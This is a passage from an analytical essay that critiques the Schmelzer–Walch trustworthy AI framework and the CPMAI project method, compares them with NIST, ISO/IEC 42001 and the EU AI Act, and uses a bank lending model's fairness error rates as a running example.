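Lupo and colleagues want AI assurance to follow cybersecurity, which moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring. They propose that an organization break a claim such as "the agent treats districts alike" into specific controls and link each control to evidence from logs or tests. Software then marks each control as passed or failed and combines the results, so one failed control can undermine the claim that depends on it. The team compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that they relied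 on documents and lacked the necessary automation. The team's own framework reached the level it calls "posture-ready", but on a benchmark of the team's own design. The team also applied the method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, using Australian government guardrails. This shows that the method can be set up, but does not establish that it catches more failures than an audit.

The argument is still a good one against annual audits of agents. It is weaker against the governed layer, because Schmelzer and Walch call for monitoring and traceability as well as audits, and they don't specify how often to audit. But that omission means a bank could audit once a year and still comply. Continuous monitoring is also limited, because it runs only the checks that somebody thought to write. If nobody at the bank had thought to compare districts, monitoring would not flag the extra paperwork.

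### Where the layers overlap

Bias, misuse and the black box each appear in more than one layer. For bias, the overlap is mostly harmless, because the ethical layer calls for reducing it and the transparent layer calls for showing it, and a bank could do either while neglecting the other. Misuse is similar, in that the responsible layer covers it as a design question, such as whether a loan officer could use the software to pressure vulnerable borrowers. The governed layer covers it through security, which would stop an intruder but not that officer.

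The transparent and explainable layers duplicate each other on the black box problem. Schmelzer and Walch say that transparency turns a "mysterious black box" into something people can inspect, and that explainability tackles the "black box" problem. Under transparent AI, users should learn how decisions were made and what data influenced them, and under explainable AI, they should learn what data or factors contributed to a specific decision. A bank could not do one without the other. If it gave the two layers to different teams, each might assume that the other was writing to applicants. The simplest fix would be to move the item on individual decisions out of the transparent layer, which would also match the distinction the hosts made in their 2024 podcast.

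Schmelzer and Walch see no defect in the overlap between the five terms, which they describe as layers, as in a cake, and "not separate ideas". Cognilytica earlier described trustworthy AI as a spectrum across societal, systemic and technical areas. On this view, a problem such as bias should appear several times, because executives, auditors and engineers each deal with a different part of it. This is a reasonable case for layers, provided their work differs from one layer to the next.

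Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain consider a universal framework for trustworthy AI infeasible, because the meanings of terms such as fairness and accountability depend on a community's history, values and laws. They would stop using "responsible AI" and "ethical AI" as substitutes for "trustworthy AI", and they advise organizations to define and measure particular attributes, such as reliability, security or explainability. Their Set–Formalize–Measure–Act procedure turns business and legal requirements into benchmarks or tests.

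The objection does not fully apply to the framework as its founders have presented it, because Cognilytica advises each organization to write its own version, which leaves room for local law and values. Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain also found many of the same attributes in the principles of four different bodies, including UNESCO and the engineering association IEEE, so a common list of topics seems feasible. Set–Formalize–Measure–Act is itself a general procedure for any organization.

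Their point about measurement is stronger. A bank could work through all 22 principles in these three layers without setting any measure that would show it had failed. For the lending system, such measures might include the share of refused applicants who succeed after following the bank's explanation, or the number of days before someone notices that the agent has changed its behavior. The five layers can help the bank decide where it needs measures, but its own staff would have to choose them.

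## How Walch says organizations should apply the framework

The five layers leave organizations to choose their own measures, and Walch's practical advice is mostly about who should make those choices and when. In *Sustainable AI Starts with Trustworthy AI*, an August 2026 article under her byline alone, she argues that principles often break down because executives write them while project teams make the decisions that shape the results. She recommends building the layers into what a project already has, such as its business case, requirements, risk plan and checkpoints between stages.

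### A version for each organization

In January 2024, AI Today advised organizations to start by writing their own framework covering all five layers. A bank, for example, might keep the five headings and fill in the lending laws it must obey, the products it sells and the managers responsible for them.

Schmelzer and Walch say the organization then needs project managers, product owners, data scientists, ethicists, lawyers, compliance staff and leaders. This mix suits a decision like the bank's choice of a fairness measure, because a data scientist can work out how each measure would affect approvals, a lawyer knows which are lawful, and an executive can accept the cost. But nobody on the list represents the applicants. In *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023)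 warn that no framework can replace consulting the communities a system affects. Walch comes closer to this in her 2026 article, where she wants people to feel "they have a voice" in how an organization uses AI, but she does not explain how a bank would give applicants one.

The group's main work is to ask questions at every layer. In her 2026 article, Walch relabels the layers and provides questions for the first three. For the last two, she lists duties, which are rephrased here as questions.

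| Layer | Label in 2026 | Questions for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI | Societal responsibility | Who benefits? Who might be harmed? What are the long-term social and environmental effects? |
| Responsible AI | Responsible use | Should we build this system at all? |
| Transparent AI | Transparency | When is AI in use, what part does it play in decisions, and where can people turn if the result is wrong? |
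| Governed AI | Governance | Who oversees the system, and who updates it when new risks appear? |
| Explainable AI | Algorithmic explainability | What reasons or evidence support a result, and can its users interpret them? |

Two of these additions improve on the 2025 principles, which did not mention the environment or a way to challenge a wrong result. The question of whether to build the system is in the responsible layer, although by the founders' own distinction it belongs in the ethical one.

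Like the principles, the questions come with no standard for judging whether an answer is good enough. Walch wants organizations to measure trust, fairness and sustainability alongside financial return, which would help, but she does not suggest how to measure any of them.

### The six phases of CPMAI

CPMAI is the method meant to turn these questions into scheduled work. Schmelzer said on Kimberly Nevala's podcast Pondering AI that in 2018 he and Walch "resurrected" CRISP-DM, an older process for data-mining projects, and extended it for AI with help from government bodies and companies.

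Schmelzer illustrated the need for it with a story from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng's team built a system for reading radiology images that worked well at Stanford's hospital but failed at an older hospital nearby, which had older machines and slightly different protocols. The people and the technology were the same, but the data had changed. Schmelzer concluded that a team should study the problem and the data before it picks a model.

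PMI replaced version 7 of the CPMAI certification with its own PMI-CPMAI on 30 September 2025. The six phases below come from Walch and Schmelzer's *PMI-CPMAI™* (2025), and the compliance entries for phases 2 and 3 come from PMI's course outline.

| Phase | Main work | Trustworthy-AI checks named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business understanding | Define the problem, decide whether AI suits it, set criteria for success | None |
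| 2. Data understanding | Find the data and assess its quality | Compliance |
| 3. Data preparation | Clean, combine and label the data | Compliance |
| 4. Model development | Choose, train and tune a model, then validate it on separate data | None |
| 5. Model evaluation | Measure accuracy and errors, compare results with business goals | Bias, fairness, explainability, compliance |
| 6. Model operationalization | Deploy, monitor and retrain | Compliance, traceability, accountability |

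Walch and Schmelzer say CPMAI embeds ethical oversight in every phase, but most of the checks they name come in the last two. In *6 Phases to Run a Successful AI Project* (2025), they also first mention a trustworthy AI framework at phase 5. This seems inconsistent with Walch's advice to project managers in July 2025 that teams should build trust in from the start rather than add it later. She gave that advice in written answers to questions that Schofield (2025) collected for a PMI forum in *What questions do you have for expert Kathleen Walch about managing AI*.

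The order matters because problems found late are expensive to fix. Suppose the bank learns in phase 5 that its training data reflects years of unfair refusals in one district. The phases are iterative, so the team can go back to phase 2, but by then it has paid for a model and probably promised a launch date, and both are reasons to play down the problem. Walch's 2026 advice to put a checkpoint in each phase is better than waiting until phase 5. The bank could choose its fairness measure in phase 1, along with its other criteria for success, and compare the districts' records in phase 2.

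Phase 5 comes close to a fairness test without quite reaching one. It includes an analysis of false positives and false negatives, the two kinds of error a model can make. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers who repaid, 800 from district A and 200 from district B:

| | Repaid their loans | Wrongly refused by the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 800 | 40 | 5% |
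| District B | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A team that looked only at the total would report an error rate of 10 percent and might well pass the model, even though a sound applicant in district B is six times as likely to be refused as one in district A. The bank would test for equalized odds by splitting both kinds of error by group, so adding that instruction to phase 5 would make a routine accuracy check also test for bias.

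### Adoption and oversight after launch

On Pondering AI, Walch separated fears about AI, which are emotional, from concerns, such as what happens to people's data. She thinks managers have to address both, because people who feel dismissed become more resistant. She also advised against blanket bans on AI tools, since staff will use them "under the radar".

Walch's approach is top-down. She says leaders should explain why the organization is adopting AI and, if they do not plan to replace people, repeatedly tell employees so. Staff should then identify the tasks that take the most time, such as writing up meetings. Nevala objected that employees may reasonably doubt such assurances and that management would have to prove them. In her forum answers, Walch added that employees should have a way to raise concerns and see what their feedback changed. That helps when employees doubt an honest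 promise, but it is less useful to a company that does intend to cut jobs. She offers such a company little advice beyond being open about its plans.

Walch's most repeated advice is that AI is "never a set it and forget it". One reason is drift, in which a model's performance declines as conditions change from those in its training data. A lending model trained while interest rates were low may misjudge applicants after rates rise. Nevala suggested another cause, which she called people drift. If loan applicants learn what lowers their scores, they will change their behavior, and the patterns the model learned will no longer hold. Schmelzer replied that he had not seen organizations address this explicitly.

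Walch gives two examples. Air Canada lost a small-claims case after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and New York City's chatbot gave illegal advice about tenancy law. Her accounts don't make clear whether the answers were wrong from the first day or became wrong through drift, so the examples support testing before launch at least as much as monitoring afterwards.

In 2026 Walch called for organizations to manage AI as a "living system" and monitor its results continuously. That is stronger than the governed layer's principles, which set no interval for audits. The bank would still have to decide which results should trigger a response. Walch partly addresses this in her forum answers, where she says a team should set thresholds that suit the use and judge the model against them, since a model will almost never be fully accurate.

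### The Defense Department column

Walch also wrote a Forbes column on how the US Department of Defense approaches ethical AI. This account relies on a short summary of the column by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2021). The summary gives three recommendations: treating ethics as an enabler, because it makes systems more robust and useful; attending to it throughout a system's life; and teaching staff enough to act as stewards who can apply the tools, without trying to make everyone an expert.

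Some of this advice may come from Alka Patel, who was head of AI ethics policy at the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Walch and Schmelzer interviewed her for AI Today's *Ethics, Transparency, and AI Policy at the Department of Defense (DoD)* (November 2020). The summary does not separate the columnist's views from the department's.

Walch has continued to describe ethics as an enabler. When a project manager at the 2025 forum asked how to include ethics without slowing innovation, she answered that ethics, transparency and bias reduction are "accelerators". This is often true, since people may not use a system they distrust, but ethics is also meant to stop a project when the team decides that it should not build the system.

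The advice on stewards is sound for most daily work. A trained loan manager could break down the error rates by district, but would probably need a specialist to interpret SHAP values.

### NIST, ISO and the European Union

An organization that follows Walch's advice may also have to deal with official standards. The three most relevant are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Union's AI Act.

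| | Legal force | What can earn a certificate or pass an assessment | Accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI framework with CPMAI | None | A person, by exam | Accuracy and error rates in phase 5; reliability and resilience in Walch's 2026 version |
| NIST framework | None | Nothing | Validity and reliability underlie its other qualities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None in itself | An organization's management system | The organization sets and checks its own requirements |
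| EU AI Act | Binding | A high-risk AI system | Article 15 requires both for high-risk systems |

The NIST framework is the most similar to Cognilytica's. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as voluntary and non-binding, and arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a process for managing risk, with no fixed set of controls. An organization using it therefore has to choose its own thresholds, just as it does with the five layers. NIST puts more emphasis on accuracy. It treats a system's validity and reliability as a condition for trusting it at all, whereas Cognilytica's 2025 list of principles has no separate item on accuracy and leaves that to CPMAI.

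Walch's framework and NIST's are also diverging. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to the framework's web page, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A year later, Walch added environmental impact to her account of the ethical layer and kept inclusion in it. A US company that relies only on the revised NIST text may not be prompted to consider either.

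ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, calls it the "certifiable complement" to NIST's framework. Outside auditors can certify the bank's management system, which may reassure its business customers, but the certificate does not establish that a particular lending model is accurate or fair.

Only the AI Act is law. It applies to companies worldwide that put AI systems on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The amended Act still sets rules according to risk, the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. The main practical change is that the duties for high-risk systems start later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as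 employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Software that judges whether individuals are creditworthy falls in the first group.

The bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to compare its error rates by ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for certain data processing to detect bias.

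CPMAI could help a bank organize its preparations for December 2027, but a CPMAI certificate is not evidence that the bank has complied. PMI's separate standard for AI in project work, published in June 2026 (PMI, 2026), deals more directly with such rules and addresses compliance with the AI Act and ISO 42001. It has eight guiding principles and five performance domains. Project managers who use PMI's material now have to reconcile the eight principles with the framework's five layers.

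In the CSET study, Narayanan and Schoeberl sorted about 40 frameworks by user and focus. They grouped CPMAI with the NIST framework because both serve governance teams, meaning executives and others who oversee AI, and both cover a system throughout its life. They single out CPMAI's first phase, which covers whether AI should be used to solve the problem at all. Data scientists would do better with narrower tools in the study, such as Datasheets for Datasets, a guide to documenting training data.

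The five-layer framework is not in the matrix, which leaves out bare lists of principles, laws and ISO standards. It most resembles the group organized around qualities such as fairness or privacy. The study recommends that group for an executive who wants ethical practice across a whole company, but warns that it can encourage "ethics washing", where a company displays values it does not act on. Pairing the layers with CPMAI is a reasonable way to address that risk, because its phases attach a task and a date to each value.

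### Evidence of need and evidence of results

The best-known figures on the gap between principle and practice come from a survey of more than 2,300 leaders by the research firm IDC and SAS. TechTarget's *How to ensure AI transparency, explainability and trust* reports that 78 percent of organizations claim to trust AI, while 40 percent have invested in safeguards to make it trustworthy. If both figures cover the same organizations, at least 38 percent trust AI without investing in those safeguards.

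SAS sells AI and analytics software, so it gains if companies conclude they need to spend more on trustworthy AI. This doesn't invalidate the figures, but they are based on leaders' answers to a vendor's survey. They don't show that the 40 percent have better systems, and they aren't about Cognilytica's framework.

No independent evaluation of projects that used the framework or CPMAI appears to exist. Schmelzer said on Pondering AI that 80 percent of AI projects fail and that following the six phases gives a higher chance of success, but neither he nor Walch has published a failure rate for projects that followed them. PMI offers personal accounts instead. *Using the CPMAI Methodology to Move Beyond AI Adoption to Business Value* describes how Takegami and Kim apply the method in their own work, but both are PMI "ambassadors" and PMI produced the article.

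Research on CRISP-DM, the method CPMAI grew out of, is a little further along. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) examines how a real organization can combine CRISP-DM with XP, a method for building software in short cycles. It cites a finding that 82 percent of data-science teams have no process model, which supports the claim that teams lack a method. The paper also criticizes CRISP-DM for neglecting agile practice, a gap that CPMAI's designers set out to fill. Nobody seems to have tested whether they succeeded.

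### The business of training

Walch and Schmelzer had a commercial interest in the framework from early on. The January 2024 episode description recommended that listeners "invest in" AI Today's training and certification. PMI now sells the successor, and Walch and Schmelzer promote it. In *PMI-CPMAI™* they blame project failures on the lack of a structured approach, which they have a commercial reason to do, and call their own certification the only one made for the purpose.

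The product is also only partly about trustworthy AI. PMI's preparation course takes 21 hours, and the exam has 120 questions. The training company Trainocate lists responsible and trustworthy AI as 15 percent of the exam, or about 18 questions, compared with 26 percent each for business needs and data needs. Passing shows that a person knows the method, but their employer may not follow it.

There is still a good case for the training. Most people who run AI projects will never read 60 ethics documents, but a course can reach them through a professional body they already belong to. Schmelzer said 1.5 million people hold PMI's main credential. The introductory course is free, and PMI's *Leading and Managing AI Projects* (2025), a 90-page guide to the method, is free to members and $24.95 for everyone else. If even a modest share of those managers learned to ask who might be harmed before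 anyone trained a model, some bad systems would probably never get built. Charging for the course does not make that less likely. PMI could find out whether the training works by asking certificate holders, but selling the course also gives it a financial reason to prefer testimonials.
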